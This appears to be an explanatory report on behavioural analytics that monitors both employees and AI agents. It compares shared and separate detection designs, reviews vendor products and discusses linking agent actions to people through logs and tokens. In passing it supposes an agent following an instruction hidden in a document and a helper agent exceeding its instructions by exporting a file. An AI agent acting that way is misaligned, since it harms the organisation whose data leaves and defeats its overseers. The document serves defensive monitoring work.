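# Behavioural Analytics for People and AI Agents: One Detection Engine or Separate Rule Sets

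## Behavioural analytics and the choice between one engine and two

User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) is security software that learns what is normal for each user, device or account in an organisation and flags departures from it. Organisations use it mainly to catch people who have valid access, either employees who abuse their permissions or outsiders who have stolen an employee's login. An entity is anything the software keeps a profile for, which for years meant people, machines and the accounts that programs run under. Organisations now also give credentials to AI agents, which are programs driven by a language model that choose and carry out their own steps with tools. Security teams must now decide whether to watch agents with the same profiles, scores and alerts they use for people, or to build separate ones.

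Suppose a purchasing manager's account signs in at two in the afternoon from a laptop it has never used and opens the contracts of a supplier she does not handle. An hour later, an AI agent that prepares her reports and works with her permissions exports the supplier's full price list to a folder outside the company's usual storage. Neither event is alarming on its own. She may have a new laptop and be covering for a colleague, and she may have asked the agent for a new kind of report. But together the events could also mean that a thief has taken over her session and is using her agent to fetch files. If one analyst watches employees and another watches agents, each sees only one of the events. To recognise the possible attack, someone has to see both and know that the agent works for the manager.

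Access controls do not help in this case because no one bypasses them. IBM's *What is user behavior analytics (UBA)?* cites the company's own threat index for the claim that criminals break into networks most often by abusing valid accounts. That is a vendor's figure, but it explains why so much of this software starts from behaviour.

### From log record to alert

Every system the manager and her agent use writes a log, and the fields in these logs have changed little in forty years. *IDES* (Lunt, Jagannathan and colleagues, 1988) describes a detection system at the research institute SRI International. Each record had a subject (who acted, and from where), an action, an object, an error code, the resources consumed and a time.

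A large organisation has dozens of such logs and usually gathers them in a SIEM (security information and event management) system. According to IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?*, a SIEM combines security events from an organisation's separate tools into a single log and analyses them for unusual behaviour and threats. A team called the security operations centre (SOC) investigates the resulting alerts and decides what to do about them. SIEM and UEBA began as separate products but came to overlap. In Gartner's buyers' guide, *Market Guide for User and Entity Behavior Analytics*, Sadowski, Litan and colleagues (2018) reported that every SIEM vendor Gartner rated a leader or a visionary already offered some form of behaviour analytics. They expected the stand-alone UEBA market to disappear by 2021.

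Microsoft's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?* describes software that collects sign-ins, locations and data access for users, and logs from servers, network devices and applications for other entities. The software uses this data to build a statistical baseline of each entity's past behaviour, then compares new activity with that baseline as it arrives. It sends anomalies to the SOC with their type and risk level, and an analyst decides whether to investigate further.

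Very few of the events that a detection system checks against its rules and baselines lead to an alert for an analyst. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company with 200 employees and 23 software services, modelled on what Google has published about its infrastructure. From one day's 422,509 events, the detectors produced 4,732 signals, which led to 85 alerts, or about one for every 5,000 events. A signal is one rule match or one departure from a baseline, and it is often too weak to justify an alert alone. The simulated company logs everything perfectly, so a real company's proportions would differ, but a similar reduction at each stage is typical. Signals usually become alerts through a risk score, which adds up the evidence about an entity. IBM gives a burst of failed logins as an example of a low score and the use of several USB drives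 combined with abnormal downloads as an example of a higher one.

### Rules and baselines

Signals come from two kinds of detector. The first is a detection rule, a condition that somebody writes in advance and that raises a signal whenever events match it. Canale used 29 rules that look at each event alone, such as one for a program that runs from a temporary folder. Canale then added rules that count events or check a list, such as one for five refused access requests within ten minutes and one for emergency access by an engineer when nobody had been called out to an incident in the previous hour. A rule needs little or no history, so it works on the first day, and an analyst can read why it fired. Canale notes that rules are weak at detecting behaviour that is abnormal only in context. For example, a rule against opening supplier contracts would make no sense in a purchasing department,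 even though it is unusual for this manager to open contracts they have never opened before.

A baseline supplies that context. Canale's baselines flag novelty, meaning a pair that has not occurred before (such as a person and a device, or a service and a destination), and volumes far from the entity's average. The manager's new laptop is a novelty, and so is the price list if the agent has its own profile to compare it with.

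*Detecting Unusual Program Behavior Using the Statistical Component* (Anderson, Lunt and colleagues, 1995) describes an early way to compute a baseline. For each measure, such as which files a user opens, the program keeps a long-term distribution and a short-term one. Records in the long-term distribution lose weight with age, typically with a half-life of 30 days, so a record from 30 days ago counts half as much as today's. The program then computes a number, Q, for the distance between the two distributions. How large Q must be to count as suspicious depends on how large it has usually been for that subject, so someone whose behaviour varies a lot from week to week has to deviate further to be flagged than someone whose behaviour is steady.

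This adjustment has a drawback, since the least regular people are also hard to monitor. Sadowski and colleagues warned that administrators and developers can behave so irregularly that profiling them becomes much more problematic, and that anyone already misbehaving when profiling starts will look normal afterwards. They advised also writing rules for such users. Most products combine rules and profiling anyway, and a single detection can use both. A sample query in Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)*, the documentation for its SIEM product Sentinel, lists failed sign-ins from countries where the user had never connected before and the user's peers rarely connect. Someone wrote the condition in advance, as with any rule, but two of its terms come from baselines.

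How a system handles a rule match matters as much as the match itself. In older systems, Sadowski and colleagues explain, a rule that triggers just produces an alert. Newer ones give each user or asset a running score, usually from 0 to 100, and analysts start with the highest. The same rule can therefore raise an alarm in one system and add a few points to a score in another. The phrase "separate rule sets" obscures this difference, because two organisations can write identical rules for agents and still differ completely in whether a match is ever combined with the evidence about a person.

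### Subjects, users and entities

Behavioural analytics has profiled things other than people from the start. Dorothy Denning published her intrusion-detection model in 1987, and Lunt and colleagues at SRI built IDES on it. IDES profiled "subjects", which could be users, remote hosts or entire computer systems. They also mentioned printers and terminals as possible subjects, but left them out because they mattered less for catching intruders.

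IDES had 25 measures for a user (including the commands used, hours of work and number of errors), 6 for a host and 5 for the system as a whole. It judged users by the session and hosts by the hour, so that it compared like periods with like. It stored anomalies from all subjects in one set of tables and showed them on one administrator's screen. The design sent rule matches to the same tables and screen, although the team had not finished the rules in 1988. IDES was thus a working system that combined separate baselines with a shared alert list before anyone sold such a product.

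Seven years later, Anderson and colleagues applied the statistics of the successor system, which until then had profiled only users, to programs, to catch one program running under another's name. They kept the algorithm but changed the measures and settings to suit programs, with memory use as one of the measures, and call this "a straightforward adaptation". They say the method should detect the impostor if the two programs behave differently and the genuine one is not too erratic over short periods.

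Commercial products narrowed the idea to people and then widened it again. Gartner's first guide to the market, in August 2014, covered "user behavior analytics", which Veriato's *The Rise of User Behavior Analytics* summarises as the search for meaningful anomalies in patterns of human behaviour. IBM credits Gartner with coining the term "user and entity behavior analytics" (UEBA) in 2015. A press release by the software company Varonis (2015) quotes the Gartner guide of that September, which advised buyers to favour vendors that profile "multiple entities including users and their peer groups and devices". Rapid7's *What is User and Entity Behavior Analytics?* attributes the change to growing threats from beyond individual users, such as from routers, servers and applications. By the 2018 edition, Gartner's list of entities included hosts, applications, network traffic and data repositories.

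The E in UEBA covered non-human entities from the start, but coverage in practice was uneven. Sadowski and colleagues found that vendors who specialised in malicious insiders did not analyse service accounts or other non-human entities at all, whereas vendors who specialised in access rights covered service accounts as well as people. A service account is a standing login under which a program runs. It is the most familiar kind of non-human identity, a term for any account or credential that software uses, including those used by scheduled jobs and AI agents. In this sense, the choice between one engine and two is an old one, and vendors had already decided it both ways for service accounts.

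Canale treats profiling people and profiling non-human identities as one technique with two names. The non-human identities in the simulation are services, jobs, machines and credentials, not AI agents, so its measurements apply to agents only as far as agents resemble those identities.

### What an AI agent adds

A nightly backup job is a good example of the older identities. It reads the same databases at the same hour and writes to the same place because a programmer fixed the steps. If it one day reads the payroll table and contacts an unknown server, something has almost certainly gone wrong, and a crude baseline will catch it.

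An AI agent gets a goal in words and works out the steps. When the purchasing manager asks for a supplier report on Monday, the agent may query one database. When she asks again on Thursday in slightly different words, or when the first query fails, it may search her mail, open a few spreadsheets and call a tool it has not used before. Both runs are legitimate. A first-time action is therefore strong evidence of a problem in a backup job but much weaker evidence of one in such an agent. In this respect the agent is more like the administrators and developers in Gartner's warning. Its short-term behaviour may also be too erratic to meet the condition that Anderson and colleagues set for programs. How much agents vary will depend on the job, and one that only sorts incoming invoices may be nearly as regular as the backup job.

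The other difference is access. Some agents have their own identity, with permissions that an administrator granted them, and the logs show the agent's name. Others have delegated access and act with a particular person's permissions. The log may then show only the person, unless the system also records that an agent was at work. Without that record, the manager's profile combines her activity with her agent's. If her agent opens 400 files every evening, that becomes normal for her account, and a thief who copies 400 files one evening fits the baseline.

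### Six parts of an engine

Choosing between one engine and two involves several decisions, because a detection engine has at least six parts, and a designer can share each part between people and agents or keep it separate.

| Part | What it does | Shared | Kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event records | State who did what to which object, and when | One store and one format | Agent activity stays in its own logs |
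| Identity links | Tie accounts, devices and agents to one another | The agent's entry names the person it works for | A register of agents with no tie to the staff directory |
| Baselines | Describe each entity's past behaviour | The same measures and models for everyone | Measures of their own for agents |
| Rules | Match conditions that somebody wrote in advance | One set for any account | Conditions that apply only to agents |
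| Risk score | Adds up signals | Signals about a person and their agent can raise one total | An agent's total ignores signals about people |
| Alert queue | Ranks what analysts read | One list | A second list, perhaps with a second team |

"One engine" here means a design in which people and agents share identity links, risk scoring and the alert queue, whether or not they share baselines. "Separate rule sets" means that agents have their own detections and scores. Many designs fall between these two, since six parts that can each be shared or separate allow 64 combinations, though many of those make no sense. A score that combines a manager's signals with her agent's requires an identity link between the two. A single queue needs scores on a common scale, so that a 70 means the same for an agent as for a person. Baselines can differ for each type of entity even when every later stage is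 shared, as IDES showed.

How the purchasing manager's afternoon appears to analysts depends on how much the two systems share. If they share nothing, the new laptop is a minor item in one queue and the export is a minor item in another, and probably neither reaches the top. If they share only the queue, both items are on one list, but an analyst has to spot the connection unaided. If they also share the links and the score, the two signals add up under the manager's name and may together cross the threshold for an alert. The same alert would appear on a day when she really did have a new laptop and a new report to write, so the shared score detects more but also causes some false alarms.

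Both designs need identity links. These links already break for ordinary accounts. Microsoft describes how an alert that gives a username without its domain causes the software to record one person as two entities. Agents with delegated access cause the opposite fault, in which the software records two actors as one entity. That fault undermines separate rule sets as well, because a rule for agents can apply to the export of the price list only if the record shows that an agent, not the manager, exported it.

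## What current products share and what they keep separate

Vendors of behavioural analytics began adding AI agent monitoring to their products in 2025, and they have divided the six parts differently. Exabeam and Securonix, which already sold UEBA for people, present agent monitoring as an extension of the same platform. One of Microsoft's three relevant products profiles people and software together, and the other two have separate detections and alert lists for agents.

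### Exabeam and Securonix

Exabeam began with separate detections for people and agents but showed both on one investigation screen. It released its first agent detections, called Agent Behavior Analytics, in September 2025 through an integration with Google's Gemini Enterprise and expanded them the following January, according to Help Net Security's *Exabeam helps teams assess their security posture around AI usage* (2026). Exabeam's *Agent Behavior Analytics*, a February 2026 feature brief, describes five models that look for risky actions, such as something an agent does for the first time or a breach of a guardrail (a limit that the AI platform enforces). The models do not profile individual agents. The software adds their signals to the timeline it already keeps for each user, so an analyst can see that a person told an agent to do something risky.

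Exabeam's longer July white paper of the same title, *Agent Behavior Analytics*, sorts agents into three tiers by how integrated they are into a company's systems and how independently they act. For chatbots such as ChatGPT, the software profiles the person and looks for changes in how they use the chatbot, such as a jump in the number of prompts. Agents in the middle tier, such as the coding tool Claude Code, work across several systems with service accounts and API keys (passwords that one program presents to another), and the software looks for anomalies in each credential. The top tier consists of "digital workers", agents with their own user account in the company directory, and Exabeam applies its whole library of UEBA rules to them unchanged. Most baselines need about 14 days of activity before the rules that depend on them can fire, as they do for a new employee.

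Exabeam recommends registering agents as users wherever possible, because its existing models then work unchanged. This is the simplest case for one engine, but Exabeam concedes that it is impractical for many agents in the middle tier. In its example, one agent may call GitHub with an API key, log in to a database under a service account and send mail from its own address. The detection engine then treats these as three unrelated entities. Exabeam describes linking several credentials to one agent as continuing research, and says it is still exploring ways to import facts such as which user created which agent. Agents that run for a few hours and stop are also a gap, because they never build up the history that many of the rules require.

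According to the white paper, the software groups detections into a case when several occur within a set period and their combined risk score passes a threshold. A case can include users, agents and devices. For the purchasing manager, the new laptop and the exported price list could form one case if the log ties the export to her account. If her agent used an API key instead, the software may attribute the export to a separate entity. Analysts then have to work out the agent's role by hand from timestamps and patterns of tool use.

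Exabeam has kept adding to the product. In July, Lagonsin's *Exabeam expands AI agent security tools with Claude* (2026) reported that Exabeam had doubled its behavioural detections for agents. In October, the company added an integration that puts prompts, tool calls and actions from Anthropic's Claude Enterprise in a single timeline (Help Net Security, *Exabeam brings AI-assisted security investigations to data that must stay on-premises*, 2026).

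Securonix calls its version Agent and Entity Behaviour Analytics. Simon Hunt, its chief product officer, argues for it in an essay, *AEBA*. He starts from the same premise as UEBA, that a permitted action can still be suspicious. If an agent usually summarises a few documents for one team and suddenly retrieves far more from unfamiliar folders, an analyst should be able to see the change even though every step was permitted. Hunt's argument for a shared platform is mostly about analysts' workload. Security teams already have procedures for investigating and escalating odd behaviour, and he does not want agents to become "another isolated discipline" for analysts to manage.

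Hunt says less about how the engine works. He mentions new detection policies for the major AI systems, so at least some of the rules are specific to agents. He does not explain whether signals about a person and an agent add up to one score. The company has since changed how it packages its agent analytics. In August 2026 it announced a feature called Governed AI Agent Detection and Response (Help Net Security, *Securonix enhances Unified Defense SIEM with AI agent detection*, 2026). In October it launched a product that combines agent analytics with UEBA. Lagonsin (*Securonix launches behavioural analytics for AI threats*, 2026) describes this product as a way to detect threats that involve both people and agents.

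Product names are a poor guide to what vendors share. Help Net Security's *Exeon expands threat detection to shadow AI and autonomous agents* (2026) reports that Exeon Analytics' new agent monitoring product, Exeon.AgentGuard, draws on data sources the customer already has. Abnormal AI also sells a separately named product, AI Agent Security, which connects each agent to its identities and permissions. But its chief executive, Evan Reiser, argues in Help Net Security's *Abnormal AI brings governance, cloud security, and threat investigation into one suite* (2026) that companies need one platform for employees, agents and cloud systems.

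### Microsoft's three products

Microsoft Entra ID Protection rates the risk of accounts and sign-ins in Microsoft's identity service. For agents, it builds a baseline of each one's normal activity and keeps a short list of detections. In May 2026 Microsoft listed six:

- **Unfamiliar resource access:** the agent tried to reach resources it does not usually use.
- **Sign-in spike:** the agent signed in more often than usual.
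- **Failed access attempt:** the agent tried to reach something it had no permission for, and failed.
- **Sign-in by risky user:** the agent signed in on behalf of a person whose account is already rated risky.
- **Confirmed compromised:** an administrator marked the agent as compromised.
- **Microsoft Entra threat intelligence:** the activity matched attack patterns known to Microsoft.

All six detections are offline, which means Microsoft computes them after the sign-in. A thief could therefore use an agent for some time before its risk level changed.

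The fourth detection connects two otherwise separate systems. If the purchasing manager's stolen session makes her account risky and her agent then signs in with her permissions, Microsoft can later flag the agent as risky too. Microsoft does not document risk passing from an agent to its user. According to its guide to the risk reports, a user becomes risky through risky sign-ins or detections on the user's own account, such as leaked credentials. The guide does not list an agent starting to misbehave as a cause, although that could be the earliest sign that someone has taken over the user's session.

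The guide also describes separate reports for risky users, risky agents and risky workload identities (the identities that applications use), with a summary on one dashboard. Each agent's entry can name its sponsors, so an analyst can see whom to ask first. As of June 2026, Microsoft still labelled the agent detections in its combined risk detection list as a preview.

The separation also affects how administrators block access. Microsoft's *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents* distinguishes agent identities from agent users, which have human-like access to mailboxes, calendars and Teams meetings. A policy that blocks risky agent identities does not cover agent users, so administrators must write a parallel policy for them. Sign-ins by agent identities are logged with those of service principals, the accounts under which applications run in Microsoft's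 directory, while sign-ins by agent users appear in a log of user sign-ins. An organisation that wants to see all its agents' sign-ins in one place has to combine records from both logs.

Purview Insider Risk Management is the second product. Companies use it to find data theft and leaks, and they set it up through templates that each define their own risk indicators and scoring model. Several templates make sense only for people. One scores employees who are about to leave and can import resignation dates from the personnel system. The Risky Agents template, as Microsoft documents it, covers agents from Copilot Studio and Foundry, Microsoft's two platforms for building them. It reacts when an agent:

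- receives a risky prompt
- gives a sensitive response
- opens sensitive or priority files
- visits a risky website
- shares files outside the organisation
- is more active than is usual for it in a day.

Microsoft applies this template by default. *Insider risk management for risky agents* (2025), a notice to administrators, describes an interface with separate sections for users and agents, where alerts about agents appear in the agents section. Microsoft scheduled the public preview to begin in December 2025 and, after revising the notice in January, general availability by late April 2026. The May 2026 documentation still marked the template as a preview, so either the release was delayed or the documentation was out of date.

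Purview still handles people and agents together in several places. Microsoft's *Deploy Risky AI and Risky Agents Policies* pairs the agent policy with one called Risky AI usage, which monitors how people use AI tools. That policy covers prompts to agents and their responses, and its detections contribute to the person's own risk score. Microsoft's training page *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls* also tells administrators to add individual agents to Risky AI usage as they would a user, and warns that agents do not inherit coverage from broader policies. Risk signals about these agents then appear in Defender XDR alongside the security operations centre's other alerts, so the centre has one list even if the insider-risk team has separate lists for people and agents.

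Sentinel UEBA, the third product, is closest to one engine. *Microsoft Sentinel’s AI-driven UEBA ushers in the next era of behavioral analytics* (Shechter and Patil, 2025) announced six new data sources, including sign-ins by service principals and managed identities (accounts that Microsoft's cloud maintains for programs). These feed the same profiles and baselines as sign-ins by people. The software looks back between ten days and six months, compares each user with similar users, and writes anomalies to one table. The measures for people have carried over to programs. In a sample query for a service principal that opens a store of passwords from an unusual country, the field that marks the action as unusual is still named "ActionUncommonlyPerformedByUser".

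Shechter and Patil do not mention AI agents. But Microsoft logs the sign-ins of agent identities with those of service principals, and Sentinel reads that log, so it probably profiles at least some agents as ordinary applications. Customers should test this before relying on it. Shlomo and Smith's *Smarter signals, broader coverage* described a further expansion in August 2026, with new data sources and a new basis for detecting anomalies.

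### Is there a case for a second programme?

Phil Venables, a former security chief at Goldman Sachs and Google Cloud, opposes a separate programme for agents, according to a 2026 SC Media column by Aviv Nahum. Nahum is chief executive of the security vendor Above Security, which hosted Venables at its booth at the Black Hat conference in August. Nahum writes that Venables "shows that AI agents don’t require a second, dedicated program" and that the question for a person or an agent is what it does and whether anyone should care.

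The argument rests on a five-stage model of how insider-risk programmes mature:

1. Data controls recognise that a sensitive document is leaving but not who is involved or why.
2. More logs add information, but fixed rules still decide what counts as a problem.
3. The programme adds behavioural baselines. Nahum says that most programmes get stuck here, because a departure from the usual is not the same as a risk.
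4. Investigation produces a verdict backed by evidence.
5. The organisation finds structural weaknesses, such as shared passwords, before anyone exploits them.

On this view, a company that can establish why an employee opened a file has most of what it needs to ask the same about an agent. That is plausible for investigations, but a team could run a single programme with shared procedures and still use different baselines and rules to detect problems with agents. Nahum's company also works on insider risk, so it has an interest in customers treating agents as part of that problem.

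Findlay Whitelaw, a field security chief at Exabeam, argues in TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence* that agents need their own baselines. An agent may legitimately work at three in the morning and call dozens of services within seconds, so the test should be whether behaviour is unusual for that specific agent. The argument could support separate systems, but it is also compatible with the single platform Exabeam sells, whose design for digital workers gives each agent its own history and uses shared rules and cases. The argument fits less well with the models in the February brief, which did not profile individual agents.

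Nahum and Whitelaw therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Neither objects to having the same analysts review both people and agents. The products differ more in whether they combine evidence about a manager and her agent. Exabeam groups it into one case when it can link the two, whereas Entra rates them separately and passes risk only from the person to the agent.

### The products against the six parts

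In the table below, "partly" means that a product shares the part for some agents or detections but not for others. "Undocumented" means that the vendor descriptions discussed above are not enough to tell whether the part is shared. The Sentinel row covers service principals and managed identities because Microsoft's announcement did not mention agents by name.

| Product | Event records | Identity links | Baselines | Rules | Risk score | Alert queue |
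|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exabeam | Shared | Partly | Partly | Partly | Shared | Shared |
| Securonix | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Partly | Undocumented | Shared |
| Entra ID Protection | Partly | Shared | Separate | Separate | Separate, except for risk from the user | Separate |
| Purview | Undocumented | Undocumented | Separate | Partly | Partly | Separate |
| Sentinel UEBA | Shared | Undocumented | Shared | Partly | Undocumented | Shared |
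| Exeon.AgentGuard | Shared | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Abnormal AI | Undocumented | Shared | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented |

No product in the table clearly shares all six parts or clearly keeps all six separate. The risk score matters most to the claim that one engine catches more, but four of the seven descriptions don't make clear whether it is shared. Exabeam's is listed as shared, but that depends on identity links the company has not finished building. A buyer could learn more from a demonstration in which a weak signal about a person and another about that person's agent arrive an hour apart than from marketing that calls a product "unified".

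### What the vendors have measured

None of the vendor material discussed here includes a test of whether a single engine works better than separate rules. For such a test, a vendor would have to run the same attacks through both designs, allow each the same number of false alarms, and count the attacks each one found. The material also gives no detection or false-alarm rates for agents, either for Microsoft's separate detections or for the combined platforms.

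Exabeam's white paper describes three attack scenarios. In one, a malicious insider alters an AI agent that handles support tickets to send customer data outside the company. Exabeam lists the signals its software would raise, such as more database queries and bulk transfers to unusual destinations. The scenario explains the design reasonably well, but it does not report how often the software detected such an attack or how often ordinary changes to an agent raised the same signals. Exabeam labels another scenario, about a compromised code-review agent, as partly a future state because the software cannot yet link the agent's credentials.

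The company's main published figure is that Nova, an AI investigator, assessed an average case in about ten minutes in the company's own security operations centre, compared with roughly five hours for a human analyst. Exabeam (2026) repeated the figure in a November press release about its place among the leaders in Gartner's annual report on SIEM vendors. Even if the figure is accurate, it covers only the time taken to deal with existing cases and leaves out attacks that never became cases. An organisation with two separate queues could also use the same kind of investigator on both.

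Securonix advertises more than 2,400 ready-made detections, for threats ranging from ransomware to insider threats, in the version of its analytics for Microsoft Sentinel. That count does not measure how well any of them work on agents, and more rules can also produce more false alarms.

The lack of figures does not mean that combined products perform badly. Customers rarely publish their incidents, and few organisations have enough confirmed attacks through agents to calculate a rate. But a vendor could plant known attacks in a simulated company, much as Canale simulated ordinary business activity, and publish which attacks each design missed.

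### What surveys of security teams can show

Surveys partly make up for the missing tests. The most relevant is from Abnormal AI, which sells agent monitoring and announced new products for it in September 2026, less than two months before publishing the results. IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior* reports a sample of 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees.

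Abnormal AI's press release (2026) reported that 43% of respondents expected AI agents to receive their largest investment in behavioural monitoring over the next two years, compared with 14% for API integrations, the next most common answer, and that 46% called their organisations "not at all effective" at establishing what is normal for agents. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (2026) reported a result that the press release left out: about two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective at establishing and maintaining such baselines. That leaves at most about one in seven who chose an answer in between. Companies may differ in how far they have got, or respondents may have had different kinds of agent in mind.

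About 72% of respondents said their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people. Yet only about half kept baselines for agents, API integrations or service accounts, while 76% kept them for user sign-ins. Some respondents may reasonably have meant that a backup job is easier to monitor than a person, or they may have been overconfident. The survey measured opinions about detection and did not test detection itself.

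With 525 respondents, the sampling error would be about four percentage points if the sample were random, so the broad result on investment is not due to a small sample. But an intention to spend doesn't show that a company will buy a product or that the product works. The 43% also doesn't show whether companies prefer one engine or two, since a company could spend the money on extending its UEBA or on a separate product. Either design would first require a good inventory of a company's agents and clear owners for them, which many companies still lack, Patricia Titus, a field security chief at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew.

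Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports on a survey of 600 security chiefs by Trellix, another security company. Of these, 78% included AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk, which gives some support for a shared programme, at least in formal terms. On average, respondents attributed 28% of insider incidents to AI or autonomous systems and the rest to people. Exabeam's *AI Is Helping Security Teams* reports a much weaker survey, of 134 visitors to the company's own booth at a London trade fair, and describes the results as a snapshot.

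Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu surveyed more than 300 security professionals about how they currently secure AI. In *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, Zeltser explains that respondents most often used general-purpose tools they already had and least often used products made specifically for AI. The survey covered AI security in general, so these tools included much more than behavioural analytics. Agent identities were among the assets that worried respondents most, but also among the least likely to have dedicated controls. Many organisations may therefore use the same tools for people and agents because they have not yet decided whether to separate them.

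## Linking an agent's actions to people and to other agents

When the purchasing manager's agent exports the supplier's price list, the software has to work out which agent acted, whose permissions it used and who is responsible for it. This task, called identity resolution, involves deciding which identifiers in an organisation's logs refer to the same actor, or to actors that belong together. It is already awkward for people, who may each have several accounts and devices. It is harder for agents because some have no name of their own in the log and others exist for only a few minutes.

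### From a log field to a person

In the company that Canale simulated, each event has a field for the principal, meaning the account that acted. Its value starts with "user" for a person and "svc" for a service. Other fields, depending on the log, identify the device, the session, the computing job or the network address. When the purchasing manager signs in from a new laptop, a system of this kind would go through roughly these steps:

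1. It reads the identifiers in the record: her account, the laptop's serial number, a session number and a network address.
2. It converts different spellings of her username to one form, so that she does not become two people.
3. It looks up each identifier in reference tables. Canale's system has three, which list the owner of each device, the service behind each job and the approved software builds. Her new laptop is missing from the device table, which is itself a weak signal.
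4. It joins the record to others with the same session number or token. A token is a temporary pass that a program presents instead of a password.
5. It stores the links it has found, so that later events on the laptop also count as evidence about her.

Canale's tables do not cover AI agents. An organisation that uses agents needs a fourth table that lists each agent, the credentials it uses and the person or agent it works for. Without this table, the fourth step can connect an agent to a person only if both appear in the same session.

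The following three cases use the same event, the export of the price list, under different arrangements. The log lines are invented and much shorter than real ones.

### An agent with its own identity

If the IT department has given the manager's agent its own account, the file store might record this:

```
15:04:11 actor=agent:supplier-reports action=export
         object=price-list dest=outside-folder
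```

An analyst can tell which agent exported the file, when, and where it went. The agent table lists the purchasing manager as responsible for this agent. The line does not show whether she asked for the export. A colleague may have asked for it, a schedule may have triggered it, or the agent may have followed an instruction hidden in a document.

Even the agent's name is less certain in practice than in this example. Graeber, in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, works through a scenario from May 2026 in which an agent called Agent001 adds a password to the template for a group of production agents. Three Microsoft logs recorded parts of this:

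- The audit log contained the action and the agent's name, but labelled the actor "notAgentic" and had no network address.
- The activity log contained the network address and the permission that Agent001 used.
- The sign-in log identified Agent001 correctly as an agent and gave the template it came from.

In its documentation of these fields, Microsoft states that any value other than "notAgentic" means an agent was involved. A detection rule that relied on that label in the audit log would have missed this event. The feature was still in preview, and Graeber suggests that Microsoft had not finished it, so the field may work by now. Until someone has tested the field, a missing agent label is poor evidence that a person acted.

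Graeber could match only two of the three records exactly, the activity and sign-in records, because they shared an identifier. The audit record lacked that identifier, so Graeber had to match it by the agent's account number and the approximate time. Its timestamp was about a minute later than the activity record's. That gap is harmless for an agent that acts once an hour, but a busy agent can take hundreds of actions in a minute, and the analyst may then attach the wrong network address to an action.

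Companies also have to update their current rules. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that agents appear in the existing sign-in logs under new labels, which older rules and alerts do not recognise.

### An agent with delegated access

Now suppose that the agent works with the manager's own permissions. She signs in, and the agent passes her token to the company's identity service, which issues a second token for the file store, still in her name. The file store then records:

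```
15:04:11 actor=user:purchasing-manager action=export
         object=price-list dest=outside-folder
```

An analyst can tell from the log line only that someone or something used the manager's permissions. The line would be identical whether she exported the file by hand, her agent did it at her request, or a thief did it through her stolen session. Other fields may help. A network address in a data centre or 50 files opened in one second would suggest a program, but that program could be her agent, a script she wrote or the thief's tool.

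The identity service usually has more information than the file store, because it issued the second token. Microsoft's sign-in logs, for instance, have a field that marks agents and a filter to show only their sign-ins. But the record can be in any of four logs. An analyst who has found the right sign-in can connect it to the export only if the file store also recorded the token's number. Otherwise, the analyst has to match them by time again.

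A better solution is to put both names in the token. RFC 8693, the OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020, distinguishes two arrangements. In impersonation, the program receives a token that makes it indistinguishable from the person, as in the line above. In delegation, the token names the person as the subject and the program as the actor. If the file store copied both fields, the record would become:

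```
15:04:11 subject=user:purchasing-manager
         actor=agent:supplier-reports action=export
         object=price-list dest=outside-folder
```

This line shows that she did not export the file by hand. It does not show whether she wanted the export, because a thief who instructed her agent through her session would produce the same line. Under the standard, a service can also accept such a token and still log only the subject. Buyers should therefore check what each application logs, as well as what the identity service supports.

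### An agent that starts other agents

Some agents divide a task and start further agents to do the parts. If the supplier-report agent hands the export to a helper, a good log might contain this:

```
15:04:11 actor=agent:helper-4f2
         started_by=agent:supplier-reports action=export
         object=price-list dest=outside-folder
```

The log line shows which helper exported the file and which agent started it. To trace the work back to the purchasing manager, an analyst also needs the earlier record in which she, or her session, started the supplier-report agent. If the helper's parent was itself a helper, the analyst needs every record in between. If any record is missing, the analyst can't complete the trace, and the helper may have stopped running by the time anyone looks. The log line also doesn't show what the parent told the helper to do. The parent may have asked only for a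 summary, and the helper may have exceeded its instructions by exporting the file.

The token standard also covers this case, because one actor field can contain another, which lets a token list the whole chain of delegation. But it treats the earlier actors as background information. A service deciding whether to allow the export considers only the subject and the current actor, so the chain is more useful to investigators than to access controls.

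Products also use the word "parent" for other relationships. In Graeber's sign-in record, the parent field contains the identifier of a template, which Microsoft calls a blueprint. Microsoft says many agents can share one blueprint. Two agents that share a blueprint may never have interacted, and the field does not show which agent started which.

Other products record which people are responsible for an agent. Microsoft links an agent that has a user account to one parent agent identity, a manager and possibly several sponsors, according to documentation from the software vendor Rencore. But the people responsible for an agent are not always the ones who give it instructions.

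### What the entity graph stores

An entity graph stores these relationships, with each person, device, account or agent as a node and each link between two of them as an edge. Canale's system adds an edge whenever two entities appear together in an event, such as a person and a laptop, or a service and the data it reads. For a company of 200 people, the graph had 671,000 nodes and 1.1 million edges after 30 simulated days.

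Such an edge records only that two entities occurred together, not which of them caused anything. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter structure called a provenance graph. Its nodes are processes, files and network connections on a computer, and its edges take their direction from operations such as reading or writing. A provenance graph can show that a program read the price list and then wrote to a network connection. That is closer to an account of what happened, but it needs detailed operating system records, which many business applications that agents use do not provide. The entity graph is less detailed but covers more systems.

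For agents, an edge needs at least a type and a period of validity. The purchasing manager could have several kinds of link to the same agent or device, and they justify different conclusions:

| Link | Typical source | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person owns device | Device inventory | Activity on the laptop is probably hers | Who was using the laptop |
| Person sponsors agent | Agent register | She is responsible for the agent | Who gave the instruction |
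| Agent acted for person | Sign-in record or token | The agent used her permissions in this session | Whether she wanted the action |
| Agent started agent | Start record | The helper was part of the first agent's work | Whether it followed its instructions |
| Agents share a template | Identity service | They have a similar purpose and configuration | Whether they were ever in contact |

A graph that stores all five as a plain "related to" loses these differences, and whoever reads the alert has to reconstruct them.

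### Why links gain most from sharing

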